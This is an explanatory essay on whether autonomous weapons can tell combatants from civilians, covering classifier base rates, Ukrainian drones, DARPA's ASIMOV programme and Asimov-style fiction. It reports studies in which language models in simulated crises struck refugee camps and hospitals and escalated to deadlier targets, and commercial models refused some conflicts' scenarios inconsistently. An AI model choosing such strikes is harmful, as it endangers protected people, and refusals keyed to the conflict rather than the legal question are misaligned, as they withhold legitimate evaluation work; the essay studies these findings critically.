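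The US military later barred crews from setting their launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The second measure seems at least as important, because it gave the batteries better information for identifying aircraft.

### Twenty combatants among a thousand people

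The same calculation gives a worse result for a robot that has to pick out people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a town square holds 1,000 people, of whom 20 are combatants dressed like everyone else. A classifier that correctly identifies 95 per cent of each group would flag 19 of the combatants, but also 49 of the 980 civilians. If the robot shot all 68 people flagged, only about 28 per cent of them would be combatants.

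In general, the share of flagged people who are combatants is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the proportion of combatants in the crowd, *h* is the fraction of combatants that the classifier flags, and *f* is the fraction of civilians it flags by mistake. When *p* is small, *f* matters far more than *h*. Catching the twentieth combatant as well would raise the share only from 28 to 29 per cent. Raising accuracy on civilians to 99 per cent cuts the false alarms to about ten and lifts the share to about 66 per cent. For 95 per cent of the people flagged to be combatants, the classifier could afford one mistake among the 980 civilians, which means accuracy of about 99.9 per cent.

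The result depends just as much on where the classifier is used. Along a trench where 980 of the 1,000 people are combatants, the original classifier would flag 931 combatants and one civilian. A commander therefore learns very little from a claim of "95 per cent accuracy" until she knows what share of the people there are combatants, and that share can change in an afternoon.

A designer can reply that a well-designed robot would not shoot someone only because its classifier flagged them. It might consider only people who have just fired at it, most of whom are probably combatants. This helps because it raises *p* before the classifier is applied. But it also prevents the robot from firing first, and the robot still has to keep track of which person fired.

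### Where to set the firing threshold

Classifiers usually produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before the weapon may fire. (Arkin's ethical governor leaves this minimum to the mission's planners.) A higher threshold spares more civilians and misses more combatants. In the same invented town square, three settings might give these results:

| Threshold | Combatants flagged, of 20 | Civilians flagged, of 980 | Share of those flagged who are combatants |
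|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Middle | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| High | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Moving from the low setting to the middle one spares 39 civilians and misses three more combatants. Moving from middle to high spares nine more civilians and misses six more combatants, some of whom may go on to kill soldiers or other civilians. Better software would improve every row, but somebody would still have to pick one. Engineers can measure how many errors of each kind a setting produces, but they can't measure how many missed combatants are worth one civilian's life.

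A programmer who chooses how probable it must be that a target is a combatant before the vehicle fires has in effect decided, even if unintentionally, how much worse it is to shoot a civilian than to spare a combatant. Suppose that shooting a civilian is *k* times as bad as sparing a combatant, and that the target is a combatant with probability *q*. The expected harm is (1 − *q*)*k* from firing and *q* from holding fire, so firing is the less bad choice only when *q* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, 90 per cent if shooting a civilian is nine times as bad, and 99 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

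The right value of *k* also varies between missions, so a single factory setting would not suit every mission. A combatant who slips past a robot guarding sleeping soldiers may kill several of them, while one who slips past a scout robot may do no harm.

The score may also overstate the probability that a person is a combatant. Suppose developers tune their software on images of which half show combatants, so that a score of 90 per cent means odds of nine to one. In the town square, the odds before anyone looks at the score are 20 to 980, or one to 49. The same evidence then gives odds of nine to 49, a probability of about 16 per cent, though the operator's screen would still show 90 per cent.

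### What the software in Ukraine can recognise

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* described machine vision in Russian and Ukrainian drones as a way to store the image of a target and stay locked on to it. If a person has chosen the target, the software only has to avoid losing it, which is much less demanding than choosing one. CSIS, whose figures run to 2024, reports that the range of automatic target recognition in Ukraine grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.

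The categories are mostly based on appearance. One Ukrainian product, ZIR, can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks, according to CSIS. The list doesn't include civilians on foot, medics or wounded soldiers. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck" and "person" as typical training categories for drones that choose their own targets. "Military truck" at least suggests a military object, but "person" covers everyone.

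Accounts of how well the software works conflict. CSIS, which interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, writes that the software can detect and classify targets faster and more accurately than people can. But Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that, according to an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots spotted in battlefield tests. The same article quotes Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, as saying that his company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. The officer's account deserves more weight than a manufacturer's because he was describing field results and had nothing to sell. Performance may also vary widely between products.

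Neither man said how often the software marks a civilian as a target, which is the figure that matters most for civilians. CSIS reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, but doesn't explain whether this is a share of all alarms or of all harmless sounds. The two measures can differ widely, and in the town square they were 72 per cent and 5 per cent. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) criticises armies for adopting such systems faster than they test them.

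Some drones already appear to choose targets themselves. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts examined wrecks of the Russian V2U, which carries a small computer for recognising and selecting targets. Those recovered in late 2025 no longer had the communications equipment an operator would need. Nobody has a reliable count of drones with autonomous functions, but they seem to be a small share of those in use. Analysts can learn from wreckage what a drone was built to do, but not how often it chose the wrong target.

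The best-documented deaths came on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station and left it to pick the exact target, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation. The drone's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a nearby building, exploded and killed three civilians. The drone failed at flying, though its recognition may have worked perfectly. The people who sent it had to determine whether a petrol station was a lawful target. Ukraine has also tested autonomous systems, against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* reports a former defence minister's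 statement that those tests killed no civilians, but outsiders can't easily check that.

A test of general-purpose AI models suggests the same weakness in recognizing protected people. The American company Vals AI generated nearly 200 views of a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked 14 models to mark the military targets. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that some marked civilians, medics, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. This is weak evidence about weapons, because nobody designed these models for military recognition and most of the images were artificial. It does suggest that general skill at interpreting pictures is not enough to distinguish military targets from protected people.

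### Snow, fresh paint and false surrenders

Learned classifiers work best on scenes that resemble their training images. Euromaidan Press gives the example of a system trained on too little winter weather, which makes errors when snow covers the ground. CSIS also lists fog, rain, darkness and dense towns as difficult conditions. In unfamiliar conditions, a classifier may still give an unfamiliar object the nearest label it has, with a high confidence score, so setting a high score threshold doesn't reliably prevent misidentification.

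An enemy can also deliberately change what the sensors detect. After Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this might confuse a drone because the plane would no longer match the stored image. Both armies also use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to target recognition. Both can be true for a while, because developers retrain the software on the latest tricks and the other side then changes them.

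Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, and decoys mostly waste ammunition. Camouflage can also endanger civilians indirectly, because an army whose robots keep missing camouflaged trucks may lower the threshold for identifying a target or widen the target profile. More civilian trucks will then be identified as targets.

Pretending to be protected is a more serious kind of deception. A soldier could learn which gesture makes a robot hold fire and use it to get close enough to attack. The law bans this as perfidy when it betrays an enemy's trust in legal protection, but it is unclear whether a machine can trust anything. If the ban covers only deception of a human mind, fooling an algorithm might fall outside it. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that this narrow reading would be hard to reconcile with the ban's purpose, which is to keep protective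 signals reliable. The ban is better read as covering deception of machines too, because a false surrender endangers the next person who surrenders to a robot, whether it deceived a human or a machine.

### The same mistake in every vehicle

Unlike soldiers, robots that run identical software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 robots meets a farmer carrying an unusual tool, and each has a 5 per cent chance of taking it for a rifle. If their errors are independent, about five robots will make the mistake, and the chance that all 100 will is practically zero. If they run identical software and the tool's shape causes the error, all of them may make it or none may. The average error rate can be the same in both cases, so a commander can't tell from that rate alone whether the robots might all fail together.

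Ukraine's industry has some of the conditions for a shared failure. According to CSIS, companies sell target recognition as a small module that fits many kinds of drone, as well as gun turrets on ground robots. One company, The Fourth Law, has supplied guidance modules to dozens of drone manufacturers. But Ukrainian forces use more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, according to *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. This variety makes a single shared failure less likely, although developers often build on the same open-source vision software and may inherit its flaws.

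Shared software also makes errors quicker to correct. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates all its listening stations remotely. An army could correct a fleet of robots the same way if somebody noticed the error and the robots had a communications link, but a faulty update would spread just as fast.

### Waiting, moving closer and firing only at tanks

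Waiting or moving closer helps most when the problem is a poor view, and a robot can risk either more easily than a soldier can. In Hipp's demonstration, the software gave lower scores to vehicles farther away, and a Ukrainian programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels wide. Moving closer can show that what looked like a rifle is a spade, but it can't show whether a man with a real rifle is a guerrilla or a shopkeeper.

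A second look may help a lot. If the classifier in the town square checks everyone twice, its errors are independent, and it flags only people it identifies as combatants both times, it will flag 18 combatants and two or three civilians. The share of combatants among those flagged rises from 28 to 88 per cent. But if a farmer's spade looked like a rifle in the first image, it will probably look like one in the next. A second look helps much more if it comes from another angle or a different sensor. Waiting also lets the robot observe behaviour, which is better evidence of intention than a single frame. But a battery that detects an apparent incoming missile has no time for either, nor does a robot under attack in a trench.

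The most effective remedy is to let the robot fire only at military objects such as tanks and radars. These have distinctive shapes or signals, and civilians hardly ever own them, so the robot's identifications are no longer unreliable because civilians outnumber fighters in a town square.

The restriction does not establish which side an object belongs to. The American pilot in the third Patriot incident attacked a real air-defence battery, but it belonged to his own side. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so even identifying the model correctly may not show which army is using it. The list must also be limited to military objects, which would exclude a propane tank. Someone still has to check who is nearby and whether the crew is climbing out to surrender.

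Those remaining checks are often manageable in remote country or on the open sea. The restriction does not help an army that wants a robot to hold a trench against infantry, because the targets there are people.

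## Can a machine learn the judgment, and how would anyone test it?

A robot that holds a trench against infantry has to judge people, and no engineer can list everything people might do in front of a gun. Software could instead learn the judgment from human decisions:

1. Engineers collect many scenes, real or simulated.
2. Officers or lawyers record whether they would attack in each one.
3. Engineers adjust the software until its answers match the human ones as often as possible.
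4. They run it on scenes that were not in the collection and count how often it still matches.

Another approach uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that generates written answers to questions. Image software first turns the sensor readings into a description, such as "two men beside a damaged lorry, one lying down, one holding a long object". Engineers add the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement to this description, and the model outputs a judgment on whether an attack would be lawful. This approach doesn't need labelled examples of battles, because the model's training text already covers a great deal about wars, laws and people.

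Both methods still produce a decision rule, but nobody has written it down. It consists of millions or billions of numbers inside the software.

### What an army gains and what it can no longer read

The main gain is that a language model can handle cases nobody foresaw. An engineer listing surrender signals in 2025 would probably have left out a sheet of cardboard with writing on it. A language model that received the words on the cardboard would very likely treat them as a surrender, because its training text contains many of the phrases people use to give up. But the model can use only what the description contains. If the image software reports "man holding flat object", the model never receives the words.

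If a machine learns the judgment, the army can no longer inspect the rule. An officer can read and dispute a prohibition in Arkin's ethical governor, but she can't do that with the billion numbers in a learned model. She can ask a language model for an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

Learned software is also harder to predict. Only the details mentioned in a written rule can affect its result, whereas any detail may affect the result of a learned rule, including the colour of the lorry. Retraining the software to correct one mistake may also change its behaviour in unrelated scenes.

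Some designs try to keep some of the benefits of learned judgment while using rules that people can read. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a language model writes general rules for robots, invents a situation that tests a rule, and uses the result to amend it. People can then review the amended rules and remove bad ones. However, the model can find only the exceptions that come up in situations it invents, and the robot still needs a way to judge whether a rule applies to the scene in front of it.

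Alternatively, software could learn only how much weight to give each consideration. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes a way to derive such weights and tries it on an imaginary autonomous weapon that must trade off proportionality against force protection, the safety of its own side's troops. The example assumes that the weapon can already score both reliably, which skips the hardest step, since lawyers have no agreed way to score proportionality.

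A more cautious option is to let learned software block attacks but never start them. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid that identifies people and objects an operator must not attack. If it wrongly marks a tank as protected, the army loses a chance to attack a lawful target. If it overlooks a medic, the danger depends on whether the operator treats no warning as permission to fire.

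### Ninety simulated crises

In a 2025 study, Drinkall tested language models that had not been adapted for war in 90 simulated crises, 30 each for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, six copies of one model played the leaders of six invented nations through 14 turns of an air conflict. Each leader could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five were strikes on civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

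All three models attacked civilian targets. Gemini-2.5 did so at least once in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90.

These percentages are the share of simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target. In each simulation, six leaders with three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions. If they had used every action and chosen at random, about 42 would have been strikes on civilian targets, so even LLaMA-3.1 avoided these targets most of the time. But an officer who ordered an attack on a refugee camp could not defend herself by pointing to her other decisions.

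Drinkall also measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated. Each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or a power station, was assigned a fixed number of expected deaths based on past conflicts. The number was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The measure adapts the casualty values in US military doctrine. The average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because the number for each kind of target was fixed, the rise means that the models moved towards deadlier kinds of target as the crisis went on.

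No human players took part, so it is unclear whether people would have done better. Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The models are also older general-purpose ones, and the study tested national command decisions, not vehicles. The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the study is evidence about what the models would choose to attack, not about whether they could identify a target, which an armed robot would have to do first.

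### Do newer models do better?

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including several from 2026, on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The models recommended courses of action and were scored on how often these respected the applicable legal limits. The three leading commercial models scored between 85 and 92 per cent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Three large models with openly available weights scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent, and three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent.

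Even the best model broke a legal limit about one time in twelve. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

The commercial models refused to answer every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues judged the violence and the dilemmas in both to be equivalent, so the refusals are poor evidence of caution. A robot that behaved the same way would hold fire depending on which war it was in, regardless of the legal question.

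Three language models marked the answers by majority vote, using checklists written by military law experts. All three were also among the nine models tested. No model could pass its own answer without another's vote, but models trained on similar text may miss the same errors. The paper also dates its tests to January and February 2026, although OpenAI did not release one of the models, GPT-5.4 Pro, until March. These problems make the ranking of the top few models unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 35 percentage points between the large and small models.

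That gap matters a great deal for vehicles. A robot with a good link could consult a large model in a data centre, but it could then usually reach its operator too. The robot that most needs its own judgment is one that the enemy has jammed, and it has to rely on whatever model it carries. To save memory, engineers often compress such models by storing each number less precisely. Li and colleagues measured what this does to the small models:

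| Model | Legal compliance at 16-bit precision | Legal compliance at 4-bit precision | Average time per decision at 4-bit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 20.3 seconds |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 18.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 17.1 seconds |

The compressed models made fewer than 15 per cent of their decisions within five seconds, the researchers' limit for tactical use. A robot can often wait longer, and a vehicle with an engine can power a bigger computer than the gaming laptop in the experiment. Small models are also improving. The results therefore show the limits of these models on this hardware, but on this evidence nobody should let a model of that size decide whom to shoot.

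### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

In January 2024, DARPA invited proposals for a programme called ASIMOV. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the contractors were to develop one measure of how ethically difficult a given scenario is and another of how ready a given autonomous weapon is to handle it. They were not to build weapons or targeting software.

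The second measure is modeled on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to practical use. The contractors had to take the Pentagon's five principles, that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and break each into things a computer can count in a simulation. They also had to build the simulator and make scenarios progressively harder, for example with poor communications, changed rules of engagement or an enemy who fakes surrender. A separate group would advise on ethical, legal and social questions.

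The plan had two 12-month phases. Coverage, the share of scenarios that a benchmark can score at all, was to reach 80 per cent in the first phase and 95 per cent in the second. Repeatability, which is how consistently the benchmark scores slight variations of the same scenario, was to reach 68 per cent and then 95 per cent. The second phase would also cut the number of inputs each benchmark needed.

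A repeatable measurement can still be inaccurate, like that of a kitchen scale that always adds 200 grams. DARPA's formula counts how often a benchmark returns the "correct level", but its worked example counts how often similar scenarios receive the same score, and the contractors define what each level means. A benchmark could reach 95 per cent by giving the same wrong score nearly every time.

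A more useful requirement in the solicitation is for "test ports", points in the weapon's software where evaluators can read intermediate steps as well as the final decision. If a simulated robot fires on a medic, evaluators can check whether the software misclassified her as a soldier or identified her correctly and fired anyway. Engineers would fix the first error with better image recognition and the second with a different decision rule. Test ports work best on software built in separate stages, because a single learned model that goes straight from camera image to firing decision may have no readable steps in between.

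DARPA (2024) named seven contractors in December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The university is working with Arizona State University on the project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The project's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, said that international debate had so far stayed general and that his team wanted to evaluate particular systems, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*. T. J. Klausutis, who manages the DARPA programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

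CoVar's $8 million contract dates from October 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). If both phases ran on schedule, the 24-month contract ended around October 2026. DARPA promised that the work would be public, but its programme page, *ASIMOV*, lists aims and no results.

### A drone that found its targets and ignored the bystanders

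*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a published result. It is probably a product of the ASIMOV programme, although it doesn't mention ASIMOV. DARPA funded the paper, several of its authors work for Kitware, and it uses the readiness levels and the five principles from the solicitation.

Diller and colleagues broke the five principles down into 135 observable quantities and tested a simulated drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. They created 215 versions of the mission by varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the targets were concealed, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone reliably told military vehicles and people from civilian ones, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets that had civilians close by, which it was not supposed to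 do. The team concludes that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely.

The failure is not surprising, because the paper's conditions for marking a target concern the quality of the identification, such as a confident detection and a consistent label from several angles. None of them concerns bystanders. The drone could recognise civilians, but it apparently had no effective rule for what to do when it detected them. It would have passed a test of image recognition alone, which is a good reason to test the decision separately.

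The scoring system is less convincing. Each task in a simulation has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's readiness score is the difficulty of the easiest task it passed. A drone that passes tasks rated 30, 50 and 80 scores 30, but if it fails only the easiest, it scores 50, because the failed task drops out of the calculation. In the paper's example, one perfect run and one such failure produce an average score of 40, which is higher than the 30 that two perfect runs would earn. The system also reports a confidence figure, which reflects the failure by falling from 100 to 83 per cent, but a buyer who compared only the readiness scores would choose the worse drone.

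The difficulty ratings have a similar problem, because each scenario is rated by its easiest feature. In the paper's example for spotting vehicles, the features are time of day, rain, fog and altitude, so a search through thick fog on a dry evening gets the lowest rating because it isn't raining. This prevents the drone from earning a high score too easily. But a scenario with a low rating may be hard in every respect but one, so the finding that the drone failed "even" at low difficulty is weaker than it sounds.

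All four of those features concern visibility, although the paper calls the result "ethical difficulty". An armoured car in plain view outside a full clinic presents a much harder ethical question than a vehicle obscured by fog. The experiment did vary the number and distance of civilians, which is closer to what "ethical difficulty" suggests. Users can adjust the difficulty tables, so two armies could give the same drone different scores.

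### Copying a person whom others trust

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether software can make decisions as a trusted human decision-maker would when experts disagree. The programme has also studied civilian decisions, including in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

Research on military medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first, shows how such matching can work. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios that often have no right answer. Each offers several choices, which the researchers label as high or low in an attribute such as risk aversion. They then give a language model a target, such as high risk aversion, and count how often it picks the choice with that label.

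The score measures how well the model follows the target, whatever the target is. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses six attributes, each with a high and a low setting. One of these settings is low fairness, so a model given that target earns full marks for choosing unfairly. Including such settings is reasonable in research because it shows whether the software can be steered. But if an army could use this control to make a robot as careful as its most careful officer, it could also make the robot as reckless as its most reckless one.

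Trust is also easier to rely on in triage than in targeting. The medic and the patients want roughly the same thing, and a soldier can sensibly say which medic he would want to make the choice. The people most affected by a targeting decision are those whom the robot may kill, such as villagers on the other side of the front, and nobody will ask them which officer's judgment the robot should copy.

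### What does a weapons review approve?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a new weapon and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For an anti-vehicle mine, reviewers can examine the charge, the spring and the weight that sets it off. These stay the same after soldiers bury the mine, so the findings still apply years later.

The review is based on the assumption that the army will use the system the reviewers examined. Drinkall notes that this may not hold for software whose behaviour varies with context or changes with updates and further training. A robot that keeps learning in the field is the obvious example, because after a month it may be using a decision rule that no lawyer has seen.

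Banning learning in the field doesn't solve the whole problem, because engineers also change software for ordinary technical reasons. For example, when engineers compressed Llama-3.2-3B, shown in the table above, they only stored its numbers less precisely, but its legal compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. If a lawyer approved the full version and the vehicle ran the compressed one, the vehicle's software would behave very differently from what the lawyer had approved. Reviewers should therefore test the exact software that will run on the vehicle, on the vehicle's own computer.

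Behaviour can change even when the software doesn't. The models in Drinkall's simulated crises chose deadlier targets in later turns, although the models themselves had not changed. A review of only the opening turns would have missed this. The equivalent mistake with an armed robot would be to test it only in single encounters and then send it out for three days.

Testing also takes a lot of repetition. Suppose reviewers want to be 95 per cent confident that a robot wrongly fires in fewer than one situation in 1,000. If it makes no mistakes at all, they need about 3,000 independent tests, because a robot with exactly that error rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all:

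(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

A simulator can run 3,000 tests quickly. Making them resemble the situations the robot will meet is much harder, especially when the enemy is trying to create different ones. Strictly speaking, the count of tests also starts again after every update.

An army could freeze the software after approval, so that lawyers would again be reviewing a weapon that doesn't change. But the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys, so frozen software would soon make mistakes that an update could have prevented. As a workable compromise, the army could repeat the same tests after each update and require a new legal review if the results change or if it wants to use the robot against different targets or in a different kind of place. This would catch many harmful changes, but not those that appear only in situations the tests leave out.

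Growing budgets are adding to the pressure on reviewers. The United States is outside the protocol, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in its weapons. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was due to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She said the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed for, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

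### The missing answer key

Only some questions about targeting judgment have answers that don't depend on who writes the test. Hardly any lawyer would defend bombing a refugee camp with no fighters in it, so a model that chooses to do so can be marked wrong. But lawyers disagree about how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge can justify, and about when a farmer who sometimes fights becomes a target, so lawyers from the ICRC and the Pentagon could mark the same answer differently.

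Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Drinkall doesn't claim to know the right answers and only compares the models with one another. Li and colleagues use checklists they describe as objective, which three military law experts wrote based on broad principles. A checklist makes the marking more consistent, but the experts had to settle the disputed questions when they wrote it, and three others might have settled them differently. The triage researchers choose a profile and measure how closely the software follows it, which is the most candid approach because the choice is explicit.

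A single score doesn't distinguish clear mistakes from answers on which experts disagree. Suppose a test contains 100 scenes. Experts agree on 80 and split evenly on the other 20, for which the test's designers use the majority view of their own panel as the correct answer. One robot gets all 80 clear scenes right and matches the panel on 10 of the disputed ones. Another matches the panel on 18 disputed scenes but gets eight clear ones wrong, including one in which it attacks a hospital. Both score 90 per cent, but only the second did something that all the experts would condemn.

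Designers could avoid this by reporting the two groups of scenes separately. They can count errors on the clear scenes and set a strict limit. For the disputed scenes, they can publish who sat on the panel and how its members voted. An army could also require the robot to hold fire or ask a person whenever the experts were split, but this requirement would make the robot less useful in the situations where an army might want learned judgment.

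If the army still lets the robot fire in those situations, someone has to choose whose judgment it should copy. A robot that matches the panel on 19 of the 20 disputed scenes has learned to agree with those experts, and a different panel could have failed it for the same 20 decisions.

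## Does fiction discuss the question more than robotics research does?

People often complain that novelists and film-makers have discussed whom a machine may kill more than roboticists have. This is hard to test if every robot that shoots someone counts as discussion. A fairer test counts only works in which somebody gives a machine a rule about harming people and the plot depends on how well the rule works. This excludes the *Terminator* films, whose machines set out to kill everybody and so need no rule for sparing anyone. Fewer works pass this test, but the best of them describe faults that engineers later had to deal with.

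### Asimov's law against harming people

Isaac Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the others.

No weapon meant for use against people could obey Asimov's First Law. P. W. Singer, a scholar of warfare then at the Brookings Institution, points out in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009) that harming people is the whole purpose of arming a robot. He adds that the other two laws suit armies no better. The Second Law would make a robot obey the enemy, and the Third would make it protect itself, although armies value robots partly because they are expendable. The First Law's ban on letting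 people come to harm through inaction would cause even more trouble, since a robot that followed it on a battlefield would have to stop both sides from shooting.

Most of Asimov's robot stories are about how his laws go wrong, and he did not offer them as engineering advice. In "Runaround", the manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law, the rule of self-protection, to protect its investment in an expensive robot, without thinking of a case in which a person's life would depend on an order. A man casually orders the robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury, and it runs in circles at the distance where the weak order and the strengthened law balance. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), a research base orders robots with part of the First Law removed, because ordinary ones keep dragging scientists away from brief doses of radiation. Matthias fears that an army would do something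 similar to Arkin's ethical governor if the governor got in the way.

*The Naked Sun* (1957) comes closest to discussing autonomous weapons. In it, a detective works out that a robot could fight a war without knowingly breaking the First Law if its owner put it in charge of a warship and let it assume that all other ships were empty. Singer describes another Asimov story in which robots count only members of one group as human and commit genocide while following the laws. In both cases, the robots obey the laws as written but rely on a false assumption or a false definition of "human". A coded ban on attacking civilians fails in the same way when the perception software labels a farmer as a soldier.

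Asimov mostly skips the problem of recognition. His robots can usually recognise a human and tell what would hurt him. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told Singer that his robots don't follow the laws because "I can't build Asimov's laws in them". The roboticist Daniel Wilson complained that the laws are written in English, which nobody knows how to program. A speaker at the World Science Festival said that programmers can handle compound interest because it has a precise definition, but that nobody knows how to make a machine recognise harm in general.

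### Tags, dropped guns and honourable tanks

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), United Nations troops fighting the Soviet Union rely on "claws", small burrowing machines that cut up anything alive. The troops wear a wrist tab that keeps the claws away. Automatic underground factories build and redesign the claws. The new models look like a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, and once soldiers from either side let them into a bunker, they kill everyone inside.

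The tab marks the people to spare, so anyone without one is a target. This reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. It also makes each soldier's life depend on a device that can fail, as the British Tornado's transponder apparently did in 2003. The disguises of Dick's machines are also what lawyers call perfidy, and they cause the harm lawyers would predict, since by the end nobody dares help a wounded man.

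The best-known scene about a robot and a surrender is in *RoboCop* (1987). During a boardroom demonstration, a junior executive points a pistol at ED-209, a large two-legged police robot, which orders him to drop the gun within 20 seconds. He drops it, but the robot keeps counting and then shoots him. The film never establishes whether the robot failed to detect that he had dropped the gun, or detected it but had no instruction to stop. Test ports like those DARPA asked for would show which fault occurred. In a later scene that satirizes military buyers, the executive in charge of ED-209 says that he had a guaranteed military sale, with 25 years of spare parts, and didn't care whether the robot worked.

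In a talk on *Wired for War*, his book about military robots, Singer (2009) compares this scene with a real accident in South Africa, where an anti-aircraft cannon fired in a circle and killed nine soldiers. He blames a software glitch. The comparison is loose, because the cannon was not judging whether anyone had surrendered.

Keith Laumer's Bolo stories, which began in 1960, are about huge intelligent tanks that share a regiment's code of honour. In "The Last Command" (1967), builders' explosives wake a Bolo that has been buried since a war decades earlier. It takes the blasts for an enemy attack, digs itself out and heads for the nearby city. An old veteran who once served with it persuades it to stop. The tank is loyal but acts on outdated information, which is a danger for any weapon that stays active after the situation has changed. Laumer could leave "honour" undefined because his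 readers already have an idea of it, but an engineer would have to define it.

### Attacks that nobody signs for

Daniel Suarez's novel *Kill Decision* (2012) is about swarms of drones that choose their own targets. The drones need no radio link to an operator, so investigators have no signal to trace and the victims don't know whom to retaliate against. Suarez regarded the danger as real. Siegel (2013) reports in *How about we* not *make killer robots* that Suarez told a TED audience he had not come to talk about fiction.

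In the talk, which DigitalCast transcribes, he showed a map of a social group drawn from the data its members leave behind. Marketing software can use such a map to identify organisers and opinion-makers and send them free samples. A government or a gang could use the same information to decide whom to kill. The target profile would describe a person's place in a network, which neither camouflage nor surrendering would change.

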